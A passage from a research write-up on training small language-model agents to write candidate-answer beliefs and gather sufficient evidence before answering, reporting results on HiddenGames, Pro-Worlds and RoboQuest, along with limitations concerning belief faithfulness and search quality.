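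| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

Unlike the first two benchmarks, RoboQuest, a set of household robot tasks in simulated kitchens, has no exact posterior, so the researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once the agent had met all the task's requirements for gathering it. RLVB agents answered with sufficient evidence in 74% of RoboQuest episodes, compared with 36% for the untrained models. The habit of waiting for evidence therefore carried over to tasks where the training signal can't be computed. The agents still had a lot of room to improve, since the teacher solved 97.5% of HiddenGames and all of Pro-Worlds.

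### Better beliefs or better use of them?

Training barely improved the written beliefs. On HiddenGames, the share of exact lines rose from 48% to 60% for one model, mainly because it wrote fewer unreadable lines, and fell for the other two. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell for all three. Training instead changed how the agents acted on their beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and the line listed several answers, RLVB agents gave a final answer on at most 2.2% of turns.

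An agent can learn to state its uncertainty more accurately without learning how to act on it. In one comparison, adding a direct reward for the line raised the share of exact lines on HiddenGames from 39% to 57%, but accuracy there hardly changed, and on RoboQuest it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. When the researchers rewarded only the line, accuracy on HiddenGames was the same as before training.

It is unclear whether the written belief causes the agent's choice or both come from the same earlier computation. Some results suggest that the written belief matters more than the evidence. In the tasks with objects on a table, such as the cups, RLVB agents whose written belief named a single answer gave a final answer 78.5% of the time when the evidence was insufficient and 78.6% when it was sufficient. But across five HiddenGames tasks, one of the models answered after 66% of the single-answer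 beliefs that the evidence supported and 32% of those it didn't. A different mix of tasks could explain this difference, or the model could be using information that it left out of the written belief. To test directly whether the belief causes the choice, researchers could replace "cups 2, 4" with "cup 4" after the model writes it, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model stops searching.

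RLVB agents gained by searching for longer, but they did not learn to search better. They chose one of the teacher's preferred actions in 40% of HiddenGames states, compared with 37% for the untrained models, and each step added about as much evidence as before training. A Bayes-optimal agent has to decide both where to look and when to stop, and this training improved only the decision about when to stop.

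A list of possible answers is a crude belief, but it works here because each observation either rules out an answer or leaves it in place. For a bandit arm that gives a reward with probability 0.25 or 0.75, the correct list would be "good, bad" after any number of pulls, whether the probability that the arm is good was 0.5 or 0.99. Bandits would be a harder test of stated beliefs because the agent would have to write probabilities and update them gradually. The results also come from small models, so they may not hold for today's most capable agents.

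An agent's stated beliefs could also differ from what its activations encode. When RLVB agents answered incorrectly in the tabletop tasks despite having enough evidence, their written belief had already excluded the correct answer in 85% to 97% of cases. Either the model had misread the evidence, or it had read it correctly and lost the information before writing the belief. Probing its activations on those turns could distinguish between these explanations.
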